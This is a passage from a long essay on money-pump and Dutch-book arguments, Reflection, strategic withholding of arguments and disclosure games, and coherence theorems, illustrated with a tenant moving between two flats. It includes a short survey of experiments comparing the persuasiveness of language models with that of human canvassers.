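| the missing heating | the heating and the short walk | moves back to the hill | £100 |

She is back in the hill flat and £100 poorer. This pump is an invented example, and neither it nor the limit on its losses below comes from the literature. The pump involves no cycle of preferences and no loop of successful attacks. It doesn't violate reference independence either, because she accepts the new argument each time she changes her mind.

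She remembers the heating, so the broker can't start again by repeating that the river flat has a lower rent. Moving her again takes a new argument, such as the landlord's letter about the new lease, and moving her back after that takes a reply to the letter. Unlike the accountant's recruiter, the broker therefore faces a limit on fees, set by the number of arguments she hasn't heard. If there are n of these and two flats, she pays at most n fees, because her ranking stays the same between new arguments. With m flats the limit is n(m − 1), because after each argument the broker could move her up her new ranking one flat at a time.

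The limit depends on her memory. The same two arguments will keep working if she forgets what the broker told her or fails to recognise them in new words.

Each move looks reasonable when she makes it. When she hears about the rent, moving seems to save her £25 a month, or £300 over a year's lease, for a £50 fee. When she hears about the heating, staying by the river would mean a longer walk and no saving. If a friend had told her both facts and the fees had gone to a removal firm, she would have lost the same amount, and few people would call her irrational.

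Unlike the friend, the broker knew about the heating all along. The broker could therefore predict the agent's loss, but she couldn't, so she lacks the foreknowledge that *Money-Pump Arguments* requires. Nobody can fully give her that foreknowledge, because telling her what the rebuttal will be means giving her the rebuttal, though she might still know that some rebuttal is coming.

### When an agent can predict its own change of view

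Philosophers have studied a similar problem about beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to diachronic Dutch books, which involve changes of belief over time. In *Why conditionalize?* (1999), Lewis recalls writing the argument as a course handout in 1972, which Paul Teller published in 1973 with his permission and full credit.

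Lewis's argument supports conditionalization, the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing more, its new probability for A should equal its earlier probability for A given E. A bet on A that is cancelled unless E is true has the same result as a plan to bet on A once E is known. If the agent prices the two differently, a bookmaker can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

Suppose the tenant is wondering whether the river flat is cheaper overall. She will soon learn whether the rent includes heating, and she thinks both answers are equally likely.

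| Probability that the river flat is cheaper | If heating is extra | If heating is included | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says now, supposing each answer | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| What she will say after hearing it | 10% | 90% | 50% |

She takes the heating less seriously when she only imagines it than she will when someone spells it out. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, set out Lewis's and Teller's Dutch book as three trades. Suppose she has £100 and will buy or sell any contract at the price she considers fair:

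1. Today she pays £60 for a ticket that is worth £80 if the river flat is cheaper.
2. Today she also receives £40 for a promise to pay, after the news, £80 times her new probability. That will be £8 or £72.
3. After the news, she sells a ticket like the first one. Her price is again £8 or £72.

The first two trades leave her with £80. She owes as much on the promise as she gets for the second ticket, and the two tickets cancel out. So she ends up with £80 whatever the news is and whichever flat is cheaper.

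Reason and colleagues proved that the largest sure loss, as a share of the agent's wealth, is:

D / (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities. Here D is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the largest sure loss is 0.25/1.25, or 20% of her wealth, which is what she loses. The formula assumes she must always have enough money to cover the most she could owe on the contracts she has sold. This limits the stakes, so even at the maximum D of 1, she would lose only half her wealth.

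The loss disappears exactly when D is zero, meaning that her current probability equals the one she expects to have later. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued for a closely related principle, which he called Reflection. If Cr₀ is the agent's current degree of belief and Cr₁ its later one, then:

Cr₀(A, supposing that Cr₁(A) = r) = r

An agent that satisfies Reflection treats its future self as an expert. If it can predict which way its view will move on average, it should already have changed its view in that direction. Reflection still allows large changes of mind. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim now and thinks she is equally likely to be 10% or 90% confident next week satisfies it.

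This helps separate innocent cases of the broker's pump from suspicious ones. If the tenant can't tell whether the next argument will favour the hill or the river, changing her mind a second time doesn't suggest that anything was wrong with the first change. But if this broker has talked her out of her last five moves, she can predict that she will soon want to be back on the hill, so she has good reason not to pay to move to the river.

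Reason and colleagues study statistical models, most of which don't update by exact conditionalization. They cite earlier evidence that large language models violate a similar condition when they learn from a prompt. A model can predict accurately and still be open to a Dutch book, because that depends only on whether its predictions are consistent with each other. In their experiments on choosing which data to collect, inconsistent models often picked different data depending on which of several normally equivalent formulas they used. How much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the models were.

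### Persuasion that isn't evidence

Reflection is a bad rule for someone who expects to be fooled. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example by Patrick Maher that resembles the tenant's situation. A magician called Persi will report the result of a fair coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely. If he says "heads", the probability of heads is 95%, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly. Yet Reflection requires your current probability of heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, to be 100%.

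Briggs subtracts the error you expect. If you expect your later view to be too high by D_r when it equals r, your current view, conditional on the later view being r, should be r − D_r. For Persi this is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Reflection applies in full only if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence.

The tenant's two rows of probabilities let the bookmaker take £20 from her whichever row is at fault, but they don't show which one she should change. If 10% is a sensible response to the heating bill, she is too confident now and should lower her 75%. If she would drop to 10% only because the broker is eloquent, she can keep her present view and distrust her later one.

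Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherence and others only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will become incoherent. To tell them apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and considers every possible situation, including those in which the agent has different beliefs and wouldn't accept the bets. The bets against someone who fails to conditionalize lose in all of these situations, whereas those against someone who violates Reflection lose only in situations where the agent has their actual beliefs.

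*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that this test is too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes instead that an agent is incoherent if the bets it accepts would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for Reflection fails on this test too, but Mahtani leaves open whether there is a successful argument for conditionalization. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended a more general form of Reflection without relying on Dutch books.

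Another objection is that an agent would foresee the Dutch book and refuse the first bet, as Schick said about money pumps. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply compelling. Rabinowicz points out that the Dutch book against agents who violate Reflection, like the money pump that works against agents with foresight, requires a persistent exploiter. He uses the comparison to question whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational. The Persi example supports that doubt, since someone who expects Persi to be too persuasive is open to a Dutch book precisely because she judges his reliability correctly.

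### Changing the menu instead of the arguments

The tenant's menu contains the same two flats throughout, but a trader can also exploit some agents by changing the menu without giving them any arguments. Suppose a shopper prefers the cheaper brand of beans when a small can is on the shelf and the more expensive brand when it isn't. She has a can of the more expensive brand. A grocer puts out the small can, charges her 5p to swap to the cheaper brand, takes the small can away, and charges her 5p to swap back. The grocer can repeat this all day with the same small can, because her preference depends on what is on the shelf and not on an argument she could remember.

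But if she knows that the small can will come and go, she can easily protect herself by treating everything the grocer will offer as one menu, choosing from it once and keeping what she chose. Her ranking still depends on the menu, but nobody can profit from that.

In regret theory, people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have got by choosing differently, which can make their choices between pairs cyclic. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices from larger sets and showed that someone who chooses this way doesn't get caught in an endless cycle of trades or driven into bankruptcy.

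Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Invulnerability alone is a weak requirement, since an agent could achieve it by never trading. They therefore added maximal opportunism, a requirement about making use of opportunities for gain, and showed that the same inconsistent behaviour can also meet it.

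To derive ordinary consistency, Cubitt and Sugden combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. Together the three imply that an agent's choices fit a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose A over B whether or not some event happens, you should choose A before you find out. Anyone who argues from money pumps to a fixed ranking therefore has to defend the two further conditions, as well as the claim that an agent should avoid sure losses and take the gains on offer.

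The shopper's defence would leave the tenant worse off. The shopper loses nothing by ignoring the small can, because she learns nothing from it about the other two. If the tenant moved to the river and then ignored the heating to save a £50 fee, she would give up a walk worth £75 a month, or £900 a year, and get no saving in return.

### What caution costs

The tenant could protect herself in other ways, but each would sometimes make her miss a good move. In the invented figures, moving to the river gains her £250 after the fee if the argument for it stands. If the rebuttal arrives just after she moves, she pays two fees and loses £100.

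She could take the chance of a reversal into account, roughly in line with Reflection. If p is the probability of a rebuttal, the move is worth (1 − p) × £250 − p × £100 to her on average, so she should refuse once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If she estimates p at 80%, she refuses and misses a gain of £250 one time in five, but refusing is still better on average if her estimate is right. If the true figure is 20%, each refusal costs her £180 on average.

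This calculation has to include bad rebuttals that would persuade her. Under Briggs's principle, she should not let them change her belief about the flats. But if she moves and the broker then talks her into moving back, she still pays both fees. If she knows this will happen, she may do better to stay on the hill even when the river flat is cheaper.

Alternatively, she could wait a month to see whether a rebuttal turns up. Waiting costs her £25 if the argument stands and saves her £100 if it doesn't, so it is better than moving at once when p is above 20%. That assumes the river flat will still be available. If there is an even chance that someone else will take it, waiting is better only when p is above about 58%. Waiting also fails against a broker who withholds the rebuttal until she has moved, because during the month she will hear only the objections that she finds herself or that someone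 else volunteers.

The tenant can deal with this problem more directly by asking what the broker gains. The broker earns £50 whichever way she moves, even if the move doesn't leave her better off. This gives her a reason to check the claim about the rent and ask what it leaves out, but not to reject it, since brokers also earn fees from good moves. If four in five of their arguments hold up, a tenant who ignores them all gives up an average of £180 per offer.

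She could instead agree to move only if the broker will let her move back free of charge within a month. The broker would then earn nothing from the rebuttal and would have no reason to save it for later. But an honest broker might also refuse these terms, because tenants sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the broker. If the broker refused, she would lose a good flat.

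## Withholding, inventing and selecting arguments to steer a choice

The broker made money by choosing when the tenant heard each argument. Someone who only wants her to end up in a particular flat may not need repeated moves, because withholding one argument can be enough.

Three arguments from the original story are about the river flat. Its rent is £100 a month lower (s), the rent doesn't include heating (h), and the new lease does include heating (l). As before, l attacks h and h attacks s. Suppose the river flat's caretaker has told the tenant about the rent, and a friend has told her about the heating. Neither has seen the new lease, but the hill landlord has. If he tells the tenant that it includes heating, she accepts l and s and moves to the river. If he keeps quiet, she accepts only h and stays on the hill, and he has neither lied nor made an argument.

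### When full disclosure pays

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, asked when parties have no motive to withhold arguments. Their approach, argumentation mechanism design, resembles auction theory, in which a seller looks for rules that give bidders no reason to misstate what they would pay. Each party holds a set of arguments, and all parties report some or all of their arguments at the same time. A judge then applies a semantics to the combined reports. The procedure is strategy-proof if reporting everything serves each party at least as well as any other report, whatever the others do.

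In this first model, parties can hide arguments but can't invent them, because a verifier excludes anyone who does, much as a court discredits a witness who commits perjury. Each party wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, consider a more common aim, where each party wants the judge to accept one focal argument and cares about its others only as means to that end.

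The hill landlord's focal argument is the short walk (w). The walk is worth £75 a month to the tenant, less than the saving, so s attacks w. Now l attacks h, h attacks s, and s attacks w, a chain with the same structure as the main example of Rahwan and colleagues. The landlord holds l and w, and the tenant judges by grounded semantics.

| What the others report | If the landlord reports l and w | If he reports only w |
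|---|---|---|
| rent and heating | l and s accepted; he loses | h and w accepted; he wins |
| rent only | l and s accepted; he loses | s accepted; he loses |
| heating only | l and w accepted; he wins | h and w accepted; he wins |
| nothing | l and w accepted; he wins | w accepted; he wins |

Silence about the lease never costs him anything, so he doesn't need to know what the others will say.

The conditions for strategy-proofness depend on paths of attacks. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. The paths can run through any argument that someone might present. Rahwan and colleagues proved that, under grounded semantics, the following conditions are enough to make full disclosure each party's best strategy:

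- If parties can only hide arguments: no party holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument.
- If parties can also claim arguments they don't have: the first condition holds, and no argument that a party lacks directly or indirectly defends its focal argument.

The hill landlord violates the first condition, because three attacks lead from the lease to the walk. The caretaker's only argument is the low rent, so he or she satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because the argument from the lease would defend the argument from the low rent. If there were no new lease and nobody could check, the caretaker could invent one and win.

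The second condition is very hard to meet, because it fails whenever a party could borrow or make up an answer to an objection against its own claim. The first also excludes more than it may seem to. The hill landlord violates it just by knowing something that helps the other side, as most informed people do. Rahwan and colleagues describe a party that violates it as contradicting itself, but the landlord doesn't, since the lease does include heating and the walk is short.

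Neither condition is necessary. Suppose the hill landlord also knows that the river flat's rent is about to rise by £100. This directly attacks the argument about the saving, and nobody can answer it. He then wins however much he discloses, so he has no reason to hide the lease. Rahwan and colleagues give an example with this structure. They also state an exact condition: whenever a party loses by disclosing everything, it would also lose with any other report. They concede that this condition is difficult to apply. It also comes close to restating the definition of strategy-proofness.

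The rent rise also raises a problem for the earlier result. Rahwan and Larson state that, for parties that want to maximise the number of their accepted arguments, the procedure is strategy-proof exactly when no party's arguments directly or indirectly defeat one another. Their proof that this condition is sufficient covers every graph, but their proof that it is necessary is a single graph in which a party gains by hiding a self-defeating argument. With the rent rise, the lease still indirectly defeats the walk, but the landlord gets all three of his arguments accepted whatever the others report, so he gains nothing by hiding any of them.

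Loops of attacks make the problem worse, because preferred semantics may then give several extensions. In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan let the judge pick one at random. They show that no fixed rule can choose without treating some party or argument specially, since in a case like the Nixon diamond the two sides differ only in name. In one of their examples, a party holds two arguments that are not connected by any path with an odd number of attacks. If it reports both, only one of the three preferred extensions contains its focal argument, so its chance of winning is 1/3. If it hides the other argument, one of two extensions contains the focal argument, and its chance rises to 1/2.

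The grounded conditions therefore don't carry over to graphs with loops. Pan and colleagues prove that parties have no reason to hide anything if no chain of attacks, whatever direction each attack runs, connects any party's other arguments to its focal one. But under that condition, a party's other arguments don't affect the question it cares about, so its openness about them is of little use to the judge.

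### The difficulty of choosing what to say

The hill landlord had only one argument to hide. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) study longer disputes in which two players take turns adding some of their private arguments. On each turn, the player must get the result it wants for the disputed claim, or it loses. Neither player can take an argument back.

Making a good argument can allow the opponent to make a better one. Governatori and colleagues discuss an example in which an investigator finds a suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder. The suspect says that someone stole it, and later says that he was at a certain facility at the time. The investigator uses this alibi to rebut the first defence, replying that nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so nobody had stolen his.

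Players must therefore choose carefully which arguments to use. Governatori and colleagues report that deciding whether a winning set exists is NP-complete under grounded semantics. This means a player can check a proposed set quickly, but no known method finds a winning set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Choosing which arguments to present can be computationally hard. Suppose an adviser has to answer a long list of objections to a plan. Her arguments come in contradictory pairs, such as "sales will rise" and "sales will fall", and each argument answers some of the objections. If she uses both members of a pair, they attack each other and grounded semantics accepts neither. So she has to pick at most one argument from each pair and still answer every objection. With 30 pairs, there are over a billion ways to pick one from each. This is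 the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, uses it to prove that the argument game is hard.

This result should give a listener little comfort, because it concerns the hardest cases as the number of arguments grows, while most disputes are small. Someone with ten arguments has 1,024 subsets to consider, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. Governatori and colleagues accept that worst-case results sometimes fail to reflect how hard problems are in practice, and call for experiments and for work on approximate methods. A manipulator also only needs to find a successful selection fairly often, not every time. An honest advocate deciding what to say faces the same difficulty.

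### Colluding and spying

People often argue through representatives, who may have interests of their own. Maher considers two ways in which they could cheat. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. In collusion, the two players agree on who will win and then stage a dispute that looks genuine. Maher takes up an idea from the study of elections, that people may give up on manipulation if it takes too much computation, and compares the difficulty of cheating with that of honest play. These are the results for grounded semantics:

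| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find an honest move | NP-complete |
| Stage a dispute that the chosen side wins | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Use stolen knowledge to plan a win against every possible reply | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists generally believe that each of these tasks is harder than the one above it. Staging a dispute is harder than playing honestly because the loser must really have run out of moves, or an observer could ask why the loser gave up. The spy's task is the hardest because a plan has to cover every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on.

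Under stable semantics, espionage is still harder than honest play, but collusion is not always harder. If the aim is to have an argument accepted in all stable extensions, or in at least one, colluding to stage a dispute is no harder than finding an honest move is for one of the two players.

In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a player loses on purpose by adding a superfluous argument to a proper objection. The extra argument defeats the player's own best reply to what comes next, leaving the player with no effective move. An auditor can catch this by forbidding players to use more arguments than a move needs. This rule makes collusion harder than honest play for the two stable aims as well. But Governatori and colleagues also show that no set of fair rules can expose all collusion, because a player may have two equally defensible moves and an auditor can't blame the player for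 choosing the one that loses.

These barriers have the same weakness as before, because they depend on large disputes. They also depend on an auditor to check whether the loser had an answer left. Without that check, a bribed representative can lose on purpose just by not replying.

### Verdicts that one more argument can force

So far each party has had a fixed stock of arguments. Research on enforcement removes this limit and covers which verdicts someone could bring about by adding any argument at all. The basic result is due to Baumann and Brewka (2010), and Baumann restates it in *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?*. If the arguments in a set don't attack one another, someone can add a new argument that attacks every existing argument outside the set and that nothing attacks. The set and the new argument then form an extension. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021) extend this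 result to several more semantics, including grounded, in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*.

The new argument seldom has to attack so much. Baumann calculates the smallest number of new attacks needed. For preferred semantics, this is the lowest count, across all conflict-free sets containing the desired arguments, of attackers that the set doesn't attack in return.

In the flats example, suppose the tenant knows about the rent, the heating and the lease, and so rejects the argument from the short walk. The set {w} has one unanswered attacker, the saving. The set {h, w} also has one, the lease, since h already attacks the saving. So the hill landlord needs only one new attack, on either the saving or the lease. He could say that the rent by the river is about to rise, or that the owners have withdrawn the new lease.

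New arguments have two main limits. If two existing arguments attack each other, no addition can get both accepted together. Under preferred and stable semantics, new arguments that don't attack any old ones can't force a verdict that wasn't already available. An adviser who lists more advantages of the hill flat won't get the argument from the walk accepted unless one of those advantages also counts against the saving or the lease.

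The theorem assumes that the new argument exists and that nobody can answer it. An honest advocate may have no such argument. A dishonest one can make it up and, if the listener can't check it, lead her to any verdict without an internal conflict. Her safety from invented arguments therefore depends more on what she can verify than on the semantics.

### What a listener can learn from silence

Verification can also help when a party withholds arguments. Under Dung's semantics, a judge considers only the arguments presented and infers nothing from what a party leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied listeners who do make such inferences, and showed that if a speaker can prove what it knows, a sufficiently suspicious listener may be able to learn all of it.

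Suppose the river landlord knows the flat's monthly heating cost and could show the tenant a bill. The cost is £20, £60 or £100, and the tenant considers these equally likely. He wants her to expect a low bill, because she will then pay more rent.

| Landlords who show their bills | What silence could mean | Cost she expects from a silent landlord |
|---|---|---|
| none | £20, £60 or £100 | £60 |
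| those with £20 bills | £60 or £100 | £80 |
| those with £20 or £60 bills | £100 | £100 |

If no landlord showed a bill, she would expect to pay £60. A landlord with a £20 bill can do better by showing it, so she should conclude that a silent landlord has a higher bill, and expect £80. But then a landlord with a £60 bill also gains by showing it. Only the landlord with the £100 bill stays silent, so she can infer his bill from his silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

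The tenant has to know which way the landlord would like to mislead her. She also has to know that he has a bill, that he could show it at no cost, and that he can't forge one. In 1985, Ronald Dye relaxed the assumption that the speaker has something to show. He modeled company managers who may or may not have received news about their firm.

In an example with six landlords, three have no heating bill to show because their heating is new, and their flats cost £60 a month to heat on average. The other three have bills of £20, £60 and £100. If only the landlord with the £100 bill hides it, four landlords are silent, and the average cost among them is (3 × £60 + £100)/4 = £70. The landlord with the £60 bill still prefers to show it. But the one with the £100 bill gains £30 by staying silent, because the tenant can't tell him from the three with no bill. His silence hurts those three, because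 she expects their heating to cost £10 more than it does on average.

The more certain she is that a landlord has a bill, the less he can gain by hiding it. If nine landlords in ten had a bill, she would expect heating to cost £90 with a landlord who didn't show one.

Arguments usually fit Dye's case. A landlord can prove that he has a bill by showing it, but hardly anyone can prove that they have nothing more to say. The hill landlord could claim that he never saw the new lease. The tenant can leave him fewer excuses by asking a specific question, such as whether the river flat's lease includes heating, but only if she has thought of heating. If she hasn't, she won't notice that nobody has mentioned it.

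### Rival speakers

The tenant might not have to work any of this out if someone else has a reason to tell her. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication. Suppose that whenever the listener is about to make the wrong decision, at least one informed party prefers the right one and can prove the facts. That party will speak up, so even a naive listener decides correctly.

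This explains why the hill landlord succeeded. The landlord and the caretaker had opposed interests, but that wasn't enough to inform the tenant about the lease. The caretaker would gladly have mentioned it but hadn't seen it.

Rivals may also share some interests. Suppose the city is about to build a main road past both buildings, and the tenant could live with her sister instead. Each landlord would rather compete for her than lose her to the sister, so neither mentions the road. Even if they argue fiercely about rent and heating, she may rent a flat that she would have turned down if she had known about the road.

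### Rules for a listener who can check very little

Even a willing speaker may not have time to prove everything. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked how a listener should decide when she can check only a small part of his case. In their 2004 model, a request depends on two facts and the listener can check at most one. In their 2006 model, the speaker chooses which of his available evidence to present. The listener decides in advance what will persuade her, and the speaker then does whatever gives him the best chance of persuading her.

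A version with five facts shows what such a rule can achieve. The tenant wants the river flat only if at least three of five things are true: it is quiet, dry, sunny, warm and safe. Each is as likely to be true as false, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely cases. The landlord knows all five facts, but the viewing is short and he can prove only two.

If any two proofs are enough, he will persuade her whenever at least two of the facts are true, and she will be wrong in the ten cases where exactly two are true. Suppose she instead puts "quiet", "dry" and "sunny" in one group and "warm" and "safe" in another, and insists on two proofs from the same group. Whenever three facts are true, at least two of them belong to the same group, so she never turns down a flat she should take. She takes a flat she shouldn't only in the four cases where exactly two facts are true and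 both are in the same group. This cuts her chance of a mistake from 31% to 12.5%, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes.

She has a good reason to keep to this rule, even though "quiet" and "warm" are just as good as "quiet" and "dry". A landlord who could prove two facts from one group would have done so. If he offers a mixed pair, she can infer that at most two of the five facts are true, and she is right to refuse. Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that the listener always has such a reason to keep to the best rules, so she doesn't need to bind herself to them in advance.

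Judging arguments only by their content and strength is not enough, because two equally strong pairs of arguments can deserve different responses depending on how the speaker selected them. Franklin's method of listing pros and cons works best for someone who draws up the list alone. If an interested party draws it up, the listener also has to ask why it includes these reasons and not others.

### How far selected arguments move people

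Recent experiments with language models give some idea of how strongly people respond to a speaker that chooses its own arguments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, testing seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on issues and positions from both sides of American politics. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

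Human persuaders are a harder test for AI than advertisements, because they can respond to the person they are trying to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

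The researchers also measured real donations to charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 percentage points over a control group. The estimate for the AI was much higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.6 to 26.0 points. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers had expected to drive giving. These included appeals to emotion and anticipated regret, but also information about the cause and what a donation would achieve.

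It matters which of these led people to give, because a donor who learns what her money will achieve may have good reason to give it, while one whom the AI has pressed into a series of small commitments may not. The comparison also provides little evidence about withholding, since a persuader can state only true and relevant facts and still leave out the ones that count against its cause. The canvassers may also have been at some disadvantage because the conversations were in writing.

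These effects are hard to reconcile with Grossman and Milgrom's suspicious listener, who would ask what such a speaker was leaving out. Participants may have asked this and still found the arguments good. But they heard only one side in the conversation, with no rival to supply what the AI had left out.

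## Whether coherence arguments count against preferences built from reasons

A trader can sometimes profit from an agent whose ranking is cyclic, incomplete or dependent on context. People who make coherence arguments go further and conclude that such preferences are irrational, or that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't have them. They often appeal to theorems of decision theory, above all one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

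### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. It has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the familiar conditions, applied to lotteries instead of jobs or flats. The other two are:

- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a lottery that gives p with some probability and r otherwise to one that gives q with the same probability and r otherwise.
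- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote the proof for finite sets of outcomes in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The definitions cover outcomes, lotteries and a ranking, but not trades, prices or losses. Li mentions money pumps as a motive for accepting transitivity, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

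The theorem implies only that no utility function represents the accountant's preferences, not that she will lose money. No utility function represents the preferences of the woman who can't compare law with the clarinet either, and Petersen proved that, under stated conditions, someone like her can avoid every sure loss. Showing that an agent who violates an axiom will lose money takes a separate argument about trades, with assumptions about what the agent foresees and how it chooses.

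### Yudkowsky's case for utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must look from the outside as if it were maximizing expected utility.

One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. The administrator can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down ten of the machines, he saves one person when the same money could have saved 30. So if he saves as many lives as the budget allows, there must be some price per life below which he accepts options and above which he rejects them, except for options that cost more than he has left. This is true even if he has no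 price in mind and doesn't care about money.

Because the accountant had no consistent rates for trading off one consideration against another, she ended up at the clinic without any trader cheating her, even though the hospital was better in every respect.

For choices under uncertainty, Yudkowsky adapts a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same as 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function satisfies both, and Yudkowsky turns the conflict into a pump:

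1. A coin toss will decide whether you get nothing or go on to a prize. A switch determines the prize, which is $1 million at setting A and a 90% chance of $5 million at setting B. The switch starts at A.
2. Before the toss, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million. You prefer B, so you pay a penny to move the switch.
3. If the coin sends you on to the prize, you now prefer the certain $1 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

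Someone who looks ahead would keep the first penny, because the switch will end up at A anyway. But suppose the switch starts at B and she can move it for free after the toss. Before the toss, she wants it to stay at B, but she knows she would move it to A afterwards. She would therefore pay someone to lock it, even though she could have B for free by leaving the switch alone.

One reason a defender of these preferences could give is that only the certain $1 million removes any risk of going home with nothing. Yudkowsky grants that people may value the feeling of certainty, and that this doesn't fit the theory. But he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of $5 million.

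### Thornley's reply

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his illustrations aren't theorems and refers readers to results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the theorems cited in this debate and argues that none of them implies that agents risk pursuing dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. They do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. Wald's theorem comes closest, because it concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the results in each possible situation.

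A farmer choosing a crop without knowing the weather shows how much this assumption contributes:

| Crop | Profit in a dry year | Profit in a wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | £10,000 | £0 |
| Barley | £8,000 | £5,000 |
| Rice | £0 | £9,000 |
| Oats | £7,000 | £4,000 |

Barley is more profitable than oats in any weather, so oats are dominated, and no probability of a dry year gives them the highest average profit. Barley has the highest average profit if that probability is between 1/3 and 5/7. A farmer who avoids dominated crops therefore acts as if he were maximizing average profit for some probability of a dry year, provided that he can also divide his land between crops. But this argument assumes that the outcomes are profits, which anyone can rank. If they were careers that he couldn't compare, he couldn't assign them the numbers that the argument requires.

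Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem about losses. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, with a negative price if it would want compensation, and no trader can profit by moving it through a series of situations and back to where it started. If the agent would pay to move from the first situation to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem assumes that the agent can name a price for every move, and such an agent already has no gaps in its preferences.

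Shah and Thornley agree about what Wald's theorem implies but disagree about whether leaving out the premise that preferences are complete and transitive is a serious mistake. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Oliver Habryka compares Thornley's title to a claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that Arrow's assumptions can fail. That is a fair complaint about the title. For preferences built from reasons, though, the missing premise is what is in dispute, so Wald's theorem, which assumes it, can't show that such preferences ought to be complete and transitive.

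Wentworth, who defends coherence arguments, concedes in an answer to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) that the classic theorems don't show that a powerful agent must be a utility maximizer, because they assume properties that powerful agents don't obviously have. He also knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as people and language models are at best.

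### Whether coherence excludes anything

Shah had made a different criticism in 2018, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe. An agent can thus maximize a utility function without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

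By this method the accountant also has a utility function, one that ranks paying three fees to end up where she started above every other course of events. Maurice's cycle can be made to disappear in the same way, by redescribing his options. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money and has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

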